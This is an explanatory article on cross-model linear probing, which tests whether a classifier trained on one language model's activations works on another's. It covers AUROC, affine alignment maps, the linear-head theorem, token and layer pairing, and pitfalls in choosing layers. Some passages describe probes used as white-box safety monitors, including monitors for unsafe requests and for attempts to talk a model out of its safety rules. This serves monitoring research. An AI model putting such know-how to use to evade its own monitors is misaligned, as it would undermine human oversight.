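# Cross-model linear probing: testing whether two neural networks share structure

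## The test in outline and what it can show

Cross-model linear probing tests whether two neural networks represent a property of their inputs in compatible ways. The property might be whether a sentence is true, a review is favourable or a request is harmful. A researcher trains a simple classifier on the internal activity of one network, then measures how well it works on the internal activity of the other.

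The method has a scientific use and a practical one. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a common way of arranging examples relative to one another. A classifier that still works when moved to another model is evidence of such common structure. Developers also use these classifiers as monitors, for instance to catch misuse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out that a new model may require new labelled activations and a new monitor, which must be fitted and validated. A transferable classifier would save that work.

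### Activations and linear probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers from the vectors before it. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one vector per token. An *activation* is the vector that one layer computes at one token position in one input.

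Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) define the residual stream at a given token and layer as the token's input embedding (the model's first vector for the token) plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Its number of coordinates, the model's width, is the same at every layer, which makes it a convenient place to take activations. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have a width of 4,096, and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B has a width of 2,048.

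A *linear probe* consists of a weight vector w, with one entry per coordinate, and an offset b. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation h by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b to get a single score, w·h + b. A high score is interpreted as the property being present. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The researcher fits w and b while keeping the network's own weights frozen, so fitting the probe cannot change what the network computes.

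Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who compared them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error of a probe predicting the image's class fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they probed. Later layers cannot add information about the image that earlier layers lacked, so the error falls because the network gradually rearranges the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe therefore tests whether a property is easy to read from a layer, and the property may still be there in another form if the probe fails.

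Two ways of choosing w are common. *Logistic regression* passes the score through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which yields a probability between 0 and 1, and picks the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical version, which takes the activation at a sentence's last token and minimises

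−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | sᵢ) + α‖w‖²

Here N is the number of sentences, yᵢ is the label (0 or 1) of sentence sᵢ, and α sets the penalty on large weights and is tuned on held-out data. Alain and Bengio stress that the basic problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution and a weak result is not caused by the optimiser.

The other choice is the *difference of class means*, w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₀ that of the negative ones. It needs no optimisation, but it ignores the variance within each class. Suppose the means differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, while the within-class variance is 1 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second. The mean difference, (1, 1), weights both coordinates equally. The Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, gives (1, 1/9),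 so the coordinate with less variance gets more weight. Sadeghi and Becker note that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better than the Fisher direction, and logistic regression has the same ideal solution. But a trained logistic probe can find a different direction when there are fewer examples than coordinates, which is common in models several thousand coordinates wide. Two studies of "the truthfulness direction" in the same model may therefore transfer different vectors to the next model.

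### AUROC and the retained share

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one. A perfect probe reaches 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe separates the classes but scores negatives above positives.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the offset b and the length of w have no effect on it. This is convenient when a probe is transferred between models, because the scores may shift or change scale. However, a transferred probe that ranks the new model's examples well may still need a new threshold before it can be used as a monitor that raises alarms at a sensible rate.

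A transferred AUROC means little without a reference, because some properties are harder to read in some models. The reference is the *own probe*, trained on the target model itself with the same data. Sadeghi and Becker compare the two after subtracting chance from each:

retained share = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (own AUROC − 0.5)

If the transferred probe reaches 0.80 and the own probe 0.90, the retained share is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. Dividing the AUROCs directly would give 89%, and would give 56% for a probe that guesses at random. The share can exceed 100% when the source model supplied the better probe. It is unstable when the own probe is weak. With an own AUROC of 0.55, a change of 0.02 in the transferred AUROC moves the share by 40 percentage points, so reports of the share should include both AUROCs. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their cut-offs before looking at the results, counting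 a share of 0.8 or above as strong sharing and one under 0.5 as weak. They describe these cut-offs as round values rather than estimates.

### Why raw coordinates do not compare

In a simple example, two models have activations with only two coordinates. In model A, the positive examples cluster around (2, 0) and the negative ones around (−2, 0). The probe w = (1, 0) scores the class means 2 and −2 and separates them perfectly. In model B, the same positive examples cluster around (0, 2) and the negative ones around (0, −2). The clusters are just as far apart, but A's probe uses only the first coordinate, so it scores both of B's class means 0. If the clusters are tight, symmetrical and alike in shape, its AUROC on B is 0.5.

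Rotating B's activations a quarter-turn clockwise takes (0, 2) to (2, 0) and (0, −2) to (−2, 0). A's probe then separates B's classes as well as it did A's, so for this property the models differed only in the axes they use.

There is little reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same axes, and chance agreement becomes less likely as width grows. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/64, so they are within about a degree of a right angle. The mathematics of the transformer gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that trained models nonetheless favour some coordinates, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the updates of each dimension separately. But even if two models both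 favour some coordinates, that is no reason for coordinate 17 to mean the same thing in both, so their raw coordinates still can't be compared directly.

The experimental demonstration is older than probing. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, cut image classifiers in two and joined the first layers of one to the last layers of another. Joined directly, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of images, compared with 43% for the intact network that had supplied the last layers. They then inserted a *stitching layer*, a learned linear map between the halves. When the first layers came from a network trained on the same images, the error returned to 43% if they joined the networks after the first convolutional layer and was 50% if they joined them after the fifth. First layers from a network trained on pictures of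 places did worse at deeper joins, with an error of 65% after the fifth layer. Lenc and Vedaldi called two representations equivalent when some map takes one into the other, and their stitching layer is the precursor of the maps in cross-model probing. However, they trained it on the image labels, a practice that later work on probes has reason to avoid.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Compatible" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own experiment.

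*Linear decodability* is the claim that both models encode the property linearly. The test trains a separate probe on each model and checks whether both succeed on held-out examples. It transfers nothing between the models, and the two probes may point in unrelated directions. Models A and B above pass, and they would still pass if B arranged everything except this property very differently from A.

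*Label-free alignment* is the claim that a single map, fitted without labels for the property, lets the source model's probe work on the target model. The researcher runs both models on the same neutral text and fits a map from the target's activations to the source's. The source probe then scores the mapped activations of labelled test examples, and the target's own probe provides the reference. The map is fitted without labels because a map trained to make the probe succeed could learn the property itself and encode it in a form the probe detects. A map fitted on general text isn't trained for any particular property, and the same map is used for every property tested. Sadeghi and Becker ran this test between Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes retained 81% to 91% of the target's above-chance AUROC.

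Two other studies support the claim, one within a model family and one across families. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps to reconstruct one model's activations from another's. A probe trained on Pythia-70m, applied unchanged to mapped activations from the larger Pythia-160m, was nearly as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. The two models share their training data, which makes agreement easier. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, transferred five monitors from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without target labels, by aligning only the directions that their set of probes could detect. AUROC ranged from 0.67 for attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules to 0.97 for sentiment. When a randomly initialised network replaced Mistral-7B, results were near chance on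 four of the five properties.

*Direct transfer* is the claim that the probe works without a map. The test copies w and b into the target, which must have the same width, and scores the target's unmodified activations. Bakker and Louizos did this between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which match in both width and depth, and the probes performed at chance. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes did transfer between models when one descended from the other. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model descended from each. The reasoning models were produced by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on the original set of prompts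 rose or fell by no more than 0.027. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so the old and new directions still largely align, whereas the quarter-turn in the two-coordinate example makes them perpendicular.

The claims are nested. Direct transfer is label-free alignment with the identity map. Alignment by a linear or affine map implies decodability, because the carried probe is itself a linear probe on the target. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, probes fail to transfer directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but they transferred successfully when Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its angular distances to a fixed set of reference inputs. The two models therefore share structure that is not apparent in their raw coordinates.

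The same study also tested whether probes could predict, from the first part of a worked solution, whether a model would get a mathematics problem right. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model with public weights from OpenAI, probes trained on the model itself reached an AUROC of about 0.785. Probes transferred from other models stayed between 0.52 and 0.53, keeping roughly a tenth of that advantage over chance. GPT-OSS-20B therefore carries the information, but in a form that the transferred probes could not use. A failed transfer result applies only to the property and alignment method tested. Bakker and Louizos again used distances to reference inputs to align the models, so a fitted map might have recovered more.

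### Why affine maps are the freedom to allow

An affine map multiplies an activation by a matrix M and adds a fixed vector c. Its great convenience is that a linear probe behind an affine map is still a linear probe:

w·(Mh + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe on the target's raw activations, with weights Mᵀw. The map can therefore help locate the right direction for the source probe, but it cannot extract anything from the target that a linear probe could not extract directly.

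Allowing more flexible maps would weaken the test. Lenc and Vedaldi observe that if the first of two representations determines the input, a map to the second always exists, because one can recover the input from the first representation and then compute the second from it. Finding a map is therefore informative only if the map is simple. Allowing only rotations would be too strict, since it would rule out differences of scale and offset that don't count as differences in content. Such differences can be very large. For example, Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

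There is also a mathematical reason, which Lee and Kondor develop by imagining two language models that give identical outputs on every input. We can learn the same things from either model's behaviour, so a sensible probe on one should have a counterpart on the other. Their *linear-head theorem* proves that this counterpart exists at the point where the model produces its output.

The setting is as follows. The last layer of model A turns each input x from a set D into a hidden state h_A(x) with d coordinates. A readout matrix U_A, with one row for each of n possible outputs, turns the hidden state into n output scores, U_A h_A(x). Model B has hidden states h_B(x) of the same width d and a readout matrix U_B. The theorem makes three assumptions:

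- The output scores are equal: U_B h_B(x) = U_A h_A(x) for every x in D.
- The hidden states h_A(x) span the whole d-dimensional space.
- Both readout matrices have full rank d, which means that every direction in the hidden space affects some score.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that h_B(x) = G h_A(x) for every x in D, and U_B = U_A G⁻¹.

The proof needs only linear algebra. Choose d linearly independent rows of U_A, which full rank guarantees, and stack them into a square matrix L_A. Let L_B hold the rows of U_B for the same d outputs. L_B is invertible too. Suppose some combination of its rows gave the zero vector. By equality of scores, the same combination of rows of L_A would then score 0 on every hidden state h_A(x). These states span the space, so that combination must itself be zero, and since the rows of L_A are independent, all its coefficients are zero. Equal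 scores now give L_B h_B(x) = L_A h_A(x), and therefore

h_B(x) = L_B⁻¹ L_A h_A(x)

The matrix G = L_B⁻¹ L_A does not depend on x. Substituting h_B(x) = G h_A(x) into the equality of scores gives U_B G h_A(x) = U_A h_A(x) for every x. Because the hidden states h_A(x) span the space, it follows that U_B G = U_A. For the same reason, G is the only matrix that maps h_A(x) to h_B(x) for every x.

The two-coordinate example shows why the spanning assumption is needed. The class means (2, 0) and (−2, 0) lie on one line. A quarter-turn takes them to (0, 2) and (0, −2), but so does a reflection that swaps the two coordinates, and only an input off the line could distinguish the two maps. Full rank is also needed because, if the readout did not depend on some direction, the models could differ along that direction and still produce the same outputs.

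A probe w on model A becomes (Gᵀ)⁻¹w on model B and gives every input the same score, so under the theorem's assumptions probes transfer exactly at the final layer. Lee and Kondor extend the result in three ways. First, if the readout adds a bias to each score, the biases can compensate for a fixed shift in the hidden states, and the relation becomes affine: h_B(x) = G h_A(x) + c. Second, the same relation holds if the models agree only in their output probabilities, which do not change when all scores rise by the same amount, provided that the differences between readout rows span the space. Third, if the scores agree only approximately, with an average squared gap of at most ε², some linear map matches the hidden states with an average squared error of at most ε²/σ². Here σ is the smallest singular value of the target's readout matrix, which measures how much the scores change when the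 hidden state moves one unit in the direction that affects them least. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.04 when σ = 0.5 but 4 when σ = 0.05, and in the second case close agreement in output is only weak evidence that a linear map matches the hidden states.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a forerunner of this theorem, called *linear identifiability*, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). It applies to models, including ordinary language models, that compute the probability of an output y from the product of a representation of the input, f(x), and a representation of the output, g(y). If two such models have equal output probabilities, and the differences between their vectors g(y) for different outputs span the space, then their input representations agree up to an invertible linear map. The proof takes the ratio of two outputs' probabilities to remove the normalising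 constant, then stacks the resulting equations much as in the proof above. To check the result, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear transformations, correlations between models were stronger at the last layer than at any of the three earlier layers they examined.

Neither theorem covers the middle layers of a network, where most probing is done. The proofs work because only one matrix separates the final hidden state from the output. Many nonlinear steps separate a middle layer from the output, so two models could compute the same scores in different ways. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that extending the argument to earlier layers would require showing how the later computation constrains the earlier activations, and that the middle layers may obey weaker or only approximate symmetries.

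The theorems also apply only to models with equivalent outputs. Independently trained models disagree on many inputs, and models with different vocabularies do not even score the same list of outputs. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, read Roeder and colleagues' theorem as a guarantee only when architectures, training objectives and data match, and expect approximate agreement at best otherwise. For a pair like Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the theorems thus explain why an affine map is reasonable to try, but they do not imply that it will work.

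Experiments have given differing results on where in a network affine maps succeed. Gorbett and Jana mapped one model's hidden states into another's output head and used the hybrid to generate text. Alignment failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and appeared only in the last one or two, as one would expect from the theorems. Yet Sadeghi and Becker took activations at about 44% of each model's depth and retained more than four-fifths of the probes' performance. A likely reason is that the two tests require different amounts of agreement between the models. An output head draws on the whole hidden space at every step of the text, while a probe works if the map preserves a single direction. A probe can therefore transfer well from the middle layers even if the models differ greatly in everything else.

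### The procedure in order

A complete test runs through the following steps.

1. Choose labelled inputs for the property, the token position at which to take activations, and the layers to compare. Models of different depth are usually matched by relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total.
2. Run both frozen models on the same inputs and store the activations item by item. Keep the examples for fitting apart from those for testing.
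3. Normalise the activations, so that differences in offset and scale between the models do not pass for differences in content.
4. Train the source probe, and train the target's own probe on the same data.
5. Decide how the target's activations will meet the source probe: unchanged, through a map fitted on paired activations without labels, or as distances to shared reference inputs.
6. Limit what the probe and the map can learn by themselves, for instance with a penalty on large weights, and measure what remains with a control task, in which the labels are arbitrary.
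7. Apply the frozen source probe to the target's test examples and compute its AUROC, the own probe's AUROC and the retained share.
8. Compare the result with what simpler explanations would produce. Candidates are a classifier that sees only the text, a randomly initialised network, and a map fitted after shuffling the pairs of activations. On Tsatsos's original prompts, the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC.
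9. Match the outcome to the strongest of the three claims that the design could have refuted. If both own probes succeed and the transferred probe fails, linear decodability stands, and the alignment method is as much under suspicion as the models.

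## Choosing inputs, token positions and layers

A transferred probe can fail for reasons unrelated to how the two models represent a property. The models may have processed slightly different texts, or the researcher may have taken their activations at different words or at layers with different roles. The activations are then not comparable, and no alignment method can fix that afterwards.

### The same text for both models

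Using identical inputs is more complicated with chat models. Developers train them on messages wrapped in a *chat template*, a fixed set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Templates differ between model families, so the same question becomes a different input in Llama's template than in Qwen's.

Sadeghi and Becker gave their three models plain text, although all three are chat models. Tsatsos also left out the special token that usually opens a text, so that each base model and its successors processed the same tokens. Chat models rarely receive plain text in everyday use, so a monitor validated on it may behave differently on prompts with a chat template. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead read activations from templated prompts in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*.

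The texts used to fit an alignment map should probably have the same format as the texts used for the probe. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on web text and masked out all special tokens. They then used such a map between the chat versions of two Gemma-2 models to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They had computed these vectors at the last token of templated prompts, and the transferred vectors worked poorly, especially from the small model to the large one. They conjecture that the map reconstructs template tokens badly because its training data contained none. They did not test this, and the weak results could also be due to some of the vectors having been computed from only about ten pairs of examples.

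Each model needs its own labels when the property depends on the model as well as the input, as with whether a model knows the answer to a question, but not whether a review is favourable. Sadeghi and Becker labelled 4,000 factual questions by whether each model answered correctly in at least one of six attempts. The labels agreed only moderately between models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A transferred probe for such a property must therefore be tested against the target model's labels. Testing it against the source model's labels would count correct predictions as errors on every question that only one of the models can answer.

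### Which token to read

In a typical language model, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Sudakov and colleagues therefore use the last token, the only position whose activation can reflect the whole text. This gives one vector per text, and if both models receive the same text, both vectors come from its end. But the result then depends on a single token, which may be a full stop or a template marker. Tsatsos instead averaged the activations of the last eight tokens of each prompt, which reduces the influence of any single token.

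Sadeghi and Becker compared three ways of turning a text into a score. For truthfulness, they used a question with a supplied answer and pooled over the answer only, while for sentiment they pooled over the whole review. Scoring only the last token gave an AUROC between 0.957 and 0.983 across the three models and two properties. *Max pooling*, which scores every token and keeps the highest score, lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six cases. However, they had fitted the direction on last tokens, so this drop shows that such a direction works poorly at other positions. A direction fitted on all positions might have done better.

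*Mean pooling* averages the activations across tokens, and the direction was refitted on these averages. This lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, although none of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pattern makes sense if a reviewer's opinion shows throughout the review, while the truth of a short answer often depends on its final words. The differences are small, so either method will do, provided the researcher uses the same one for fitting and scoring, and on both models.

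Averaging activations over a completion, the text a model writes in reply to a prompt, suits properties that appear only in what the model produces, such as deception. However, two models given the same prompt write different replies, so their averages come from different texts and are harder to compare. Running both models on one fixed completion avoids this, as Sadeghi and Becker did with the supplied answers, but at least one model then processes words it might never have written. This changes what is being tested if the property describes the model's behaviour ("this model is lying"), but not if it describes the text ("this answer is false").

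### Pairing tokens across tokenisers

Fitting an alignment map takes thousands of paired activations, and using every token of a text gives far more pairs than using only the last token. Pairing activations token by token is easy within a model family, since the models usually split text the same way. Models from different families often have different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the twentieth token of a sentence may be a different piece of text in each model.

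Gorbett and Jana pair tokens by the character at which they end. Let e_A(i) be the end position, counted in characters, of token i in model A, and e_B(k) that of token k in model B. Token i is paired with the token

j = the k with the smallest e_B(k) such that e_B(k) ≥ e_A(i)

Each token in A is paired with the first token in B that ends at the same character or later. For example, A might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", which end at characters 2, 8 and 12, while B splits it into "unbel" and "ievable", which end at 5 and 12. The rule then pairs "un" with "unbel", and both "believ" and "able" with "ievable".

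The rule needs no shared vocabulary, and B's activation always covers at least as much text as A's. When B's activation at "ievable" is paired with A's activation at "believ", for example, B has processed four characters that A has not. Such pairs add noise to the fit and become more common when the tokenisers differ more. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 place the same token at the same position 92.5% of the time, but Gemma-3 matches models from other families only about 23% of the time.

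Gorbett and Jana obtained about 1.55 million token pairs from 4,000 exam questions, or nearly 400 per question. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so these pairs carry much less information than 1.55 million pairs from separate texts would.

Sadeghi and Becker used fewer pairs, but in each pair both models had processed exactly the same characters. They gave the models 8,000 Wikipedia sentences, each in full and cut off halfway at a word boundary. They recorded only the last token's activation, which gave 16,000 pairs. The last activation in a shortened sentence is the same as it would be at that point in the full sentence, because later words cannot influence it.

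### Rules for pairing layers

The same layer number can refer to different activations in different papers. Chen and colleagues record the residual stream before a layer's computation, and Sadeghi and Becker record it after, so Chen and colleagues' "layer 14" is Sadeghi and Becker's "layer 13". In a 32-layer model, this is a shift of about 3% of the depth.

Tsatsos trained each probe on one layer and applied it to the layer with the same number in the other model. This is the natural choice for a model and its descendants, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's layers. It is harder to justify for unrelated models, even if they have the same number of layers, because nothing in their training ties layer 17 of one to layer 17 of the other.

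One way to choose layers is to take them from the same relative depth in each model. Sadeghi and Becker used layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, both 0.4375 of the way through. This rule needs no data, so researchers can choose the layers before seeing any results.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, provide evidence for matching layers by relative depth. For a given text, they find the other texts with the closest activations at a given layer, then compare these lists of neighbours between models. The lists are similar for layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, and also for Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the first pair lies at nearly the same relative depth (0.94 and 0.95). The second pair lies at 0.31 and 0.48, however, and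 matching by relative depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. Either the correspondence is looser in the first half of the network, or a range of Gemma's layers produces similar neighbours. Shared neighbours are also weaker evidence than a working probe because, as Wolfram and Schein acknowledge, the texts may be close for superficial reasons.

**Highest similarity.** Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger one that resembled it most. Their measure was *singular vector canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA), which has two steps:

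1. For each model, a singular value decomposition of the centred activations finds the directions along which they vary most. The researcher keeps the top k directions and discards the rest.
2. Canonical correlation analysis then looks for a direction u in the first model's reduced space and a direction v in the second's such that the scores u·x and v·y correlate as strongly as possible over the same inputs. It repeats the search for further pairs whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of the correlations is the similarity of the two layers.

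The reduction in step 1 matters because activations have thousands of coordinates. With as many coordinates as inputs, some weighting of the coordinates can reproduce almost any pattern, so even unrelated models would appear perfectly correlated. Gorbett and Jana used SVCCA to compare final layers. They kept 64 or 128 directions, fitted the analysis on 10,000 texts and computed the correlations on 2,000 others. They also shuffled one model's activations to measure the score for unrelated data.

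Step 2 suits the purpose well because applying an invertible linear map to either reduced space leaves the correlations unchanged, so the score ignores exactly the differences that an affine alignment map could remove. SVCCA also takes little compute and needs no labels. But it measures agreement along the directions of greatest variance, and the property of interest may lie along a direction with little variance.

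The layers selected in each pair of models were at similar but not identical relative depths. Layer 3 of 6 in Pythia-70m was paired with layer 4 of 12 in Pythia-160m, at relative depths of 0.50 and 0.33. For GPT-2 small and medium the depths were 0.50 and 0.42, and for Gemma-2-2B and 9B they were 0.77 and 0.79.

**Choice on source validation data.** The researcher trains a probe at every layer of the source model, keeps the one that does best on held-out source examples, and chooses the matching target layer by one of the other rules. This requires no target labels, so it can be used when a new model has none. Sadeghi and Becker's sweep over ten depths suggests that the exact layer matters little for the quality of the probe. From three-eighths of the depth upward, the AUROC of a model's own probe varied by at most 0.04 for each property. It was far lower in the earliest layer they tried,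 for instance 0.82 against 0.97 for truthfulness in Gemma. They tested each probe on the model it was trained on, so these scores don't show whether transfer is equally insensitive to depth, and the best layer for the source may not be the best for transfer.

A researcher can also test every layer of one model against every layer of the other. The grid of scores shows where the models correspond, including correspondences that no layer-matching rule would have predicted. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 48-layer model this way requires 1,536 maps. The highest score in the grid is also biased upward.

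### Many-to-many layer maps

All these rules give each layer a single partner, although one model may spread over several layers what another does in one. Sudakov and colleagues therefore learn the correspondence from data. Their method, MATCHA, rebuilds each layer ℓ of the source model, on which the probe was trained, as a weighted mixture of all layers j of the target:

mixture for layer ℓ = Σⱼ αₗⱼ hⱼ

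Here hⱼ is the target's activation at layer j, and the weights αₗⱼ, which come from an attention mechanism, are positive and sum to 1 for each source layer ℓ. Each source layer has a learned vector qₗ, a linear map turns each hⱼ into a vector kⱼ, and αₗⱼ grows with the dot product qₗ·kⱼ, so the weights can differ between inputs. A second map, shared by all layers, takes the weighted average of the activations into the source model's space. Training uses about a thousand general prompts and no labels for the property.

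The evaluation covered 42 ordered pairs of seven models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probes detected wrong answers to trivia questions, and the table gives the probes' AUROC after transfer. "Shared map" differs from MATCHA only in how it pairs layers.

| Layer pairing | Models of equal depth | Target deeper than source | Target shallower than source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth, separate linear regression per layer pair | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
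| Relative depth, shared map | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Counting back from the output, shared map | 0.647 | 0.634 | not applicable |
| Mixture weighted by similarity, shared map | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| Mixture from optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

The learned mixture did best, but it beat relative depth with the same shared map by only 0.037, 0.004 and 0.029, and the 0.004 lead is within the variation between training runs. The two versions of relative depth differ by more, 0.049 to 0.063, even though they pair the same layers. In this experiment, the way of mapping activations mattered more than the choice of layers. The small training set may be one reason. A separate regression for each layer pair has about a thousand examples, fewer than the number of coordinates, while the shared map learns from all layers at once.

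Sudakov and colleagues got poor results when they weighted all layers using a similarity measure, centred kernel alignment. If neighbouring layers have similar values, such weights mix many layers together. Their results do not count against using SVCCA, a different measure, to choose a single layer.

The learned weights roughly match layers by depth, with each source layer drawing on a band of neighbouring target layers. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence really is many-to-many, because the map reconstructed activations much less accurately when they kept only the strongest layer in each band. But they trained the map with all layers available and removed the weaker ones afterwards, which puts the single-layer version at a disadvantage. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream also share much of the same vector, so mixing them may help partly by averaging out noise.

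MATCHA's shared map includes a small nonlinear network, and the weights change with the input, so a probe applied after it is no longer a linear probe on the target's activations. Success shows that the target carries the property in a form this map can recover, which is a weaker finding than success with an affine map. Another way to avoid choosing a layer is to join all of a model's layers into one long vector.

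### Why text generation worked only from the last layers

Gorbett and Jana's depth sweep appears to rule out most of the layers that researchers probe. They used the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers, width 3,584) and Llama-3-8B (32 layers, width 4,096). For each pair of layers, they fitted a linear map by ridge regression on the 1.55 million token pairs. They then fed one model's mapped activations into the other's output head, the matrix that turns a final activation into scores for the next token. The hybrid answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by generating text until it produced one of the letters A to D.

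| Depth | Layers (Qwen, Llama) | Qwen activations, Llama head | Llama activations, Qwen head |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one quarter | 7, 8 | 0% | 0% |
| About one half | 14, 16 | 0% | 0% |
| About three quarters | 21, 24 | 0% | 0% |
| One block before the last | 27, 31 | 67% | 0% |
| Last block | 28, 32 | 70% | 58% |
| Last block, after the final rescaling | final output | 70% | 58% |

The unmodified Qwen scored 70% and the unmodified Llama 58%, so at the last block each hybrid matched the score of the model that supplied its activations. Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility is a property of the output end of the network and is not evidence of shared reasoning. However, Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred well at 44% of the network's depth, where Gorbett and Jana found no linear compatibility.

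Part of the explanation is that a probe needs the map to preserve only one direction, while an output head needs it to preserve far more. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained just 13% to 47% of the variance in the activations of the labelled texts. A map that loses over half the variance could hardly support fluent text, but it can still preserve the truthfulness direction.

The design of the sweep may matter even more. When Gorbett and Jana map Qwen's layer 14 to Llama's layer 16, the result is at best a perfect copy of Llama's layer 16 activation. They then pass it straight to the output head, skipping the 16 layers that Llama would normally apply first. Llama's head works on final activations, so there is little reason to expect it to decode even Llama's own layer 16 activations. Gorbett and Jana do not report the obvious control, which is to send Llama's own mid-layer activations to its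 head. Without it, a score of 0% could mean either that the map failed or that the head received the wrong kind of input.

The hybrids' score of 0% is evidence for the second possibility. Guessing among four letters would give about 25%, but the hybrids produced fragments of rare words and never a valid letter. A linear classifier trained to pick the letter from the same mapped activations might have done better than chance.

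Gorbett and Jana cite a regression residual near the limit of machine precision at every depth as evidence that the mid-layer maps themselves were good. The residual more plausibly shows how precisely the computer solved the regression equations than how well the maps fit. Each output coordinate has at most about 4,100 adjustable weights, which cannot reproduce 1.55 million values exactly unless the two models are exact linear transformations of each other. When Gorbett and Jana fitted another pair of models at the final layer, the training loss was well above zero.

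Chen and colleagues ran the experiment without the shortcut. They mapped a middle layer of one model into a middle layer of another and let the receiving model's remaining layers finish the computation. With GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, the hybrid's next-token loss was 3.08, compared with 2.77 for the intact medium model and 3.07 for the intact small one. The rise of 0.31 means the hybrid assigned the correct next token, on geometric average, about 73% of the probability that the intact medium model did. When they mapped Gemma-2-2B into Gemma-2-9B at about three-quarters of the depth, the loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, which is much worse but far from total failure.

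An affine map between middle layers can therefore preserve enough for next-token prediction, at least between related models. Chen and colleagues' pairs share a family, a tokeniser and training data, while Qwen and Llama come from different developers. Testing whether the result holds for Qwen and Llama would require repeating the Qwen–Llama sweep with the remaining layers running. Until then, the late-layer finding is no reason to avoid the middle layers when testing a probe, because it shows only where one model's output head can decode another model's activations directly.

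The row for the second-to-last block fits this reading. Qwen's activations worked in Llama's head at 67%, but Llama's activations failed completely in Qwen's head. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to width, since the map from Llama to Qwen compresses 4,096 coordinates into 3,584. But the same compression did no visible harm one block later. Perhaps Qwen's last block changes its activations more than Llama's does, so skipping it does more harm.

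### Choosing layers without inflating the result

Suppose a researcher tries nine layers in each model, 81 pairs in all, and reports the pair with the highest test AUROC. Suppose the probe does not transfer, so the true AUROC is 0.5 for every pair. With 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, the measured AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.04. The highest of 81 independent normal draws is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the researcher would typically report about 0.60. If the own probe reaches 0.80, the retained share would be measured as one third when it is really zero.

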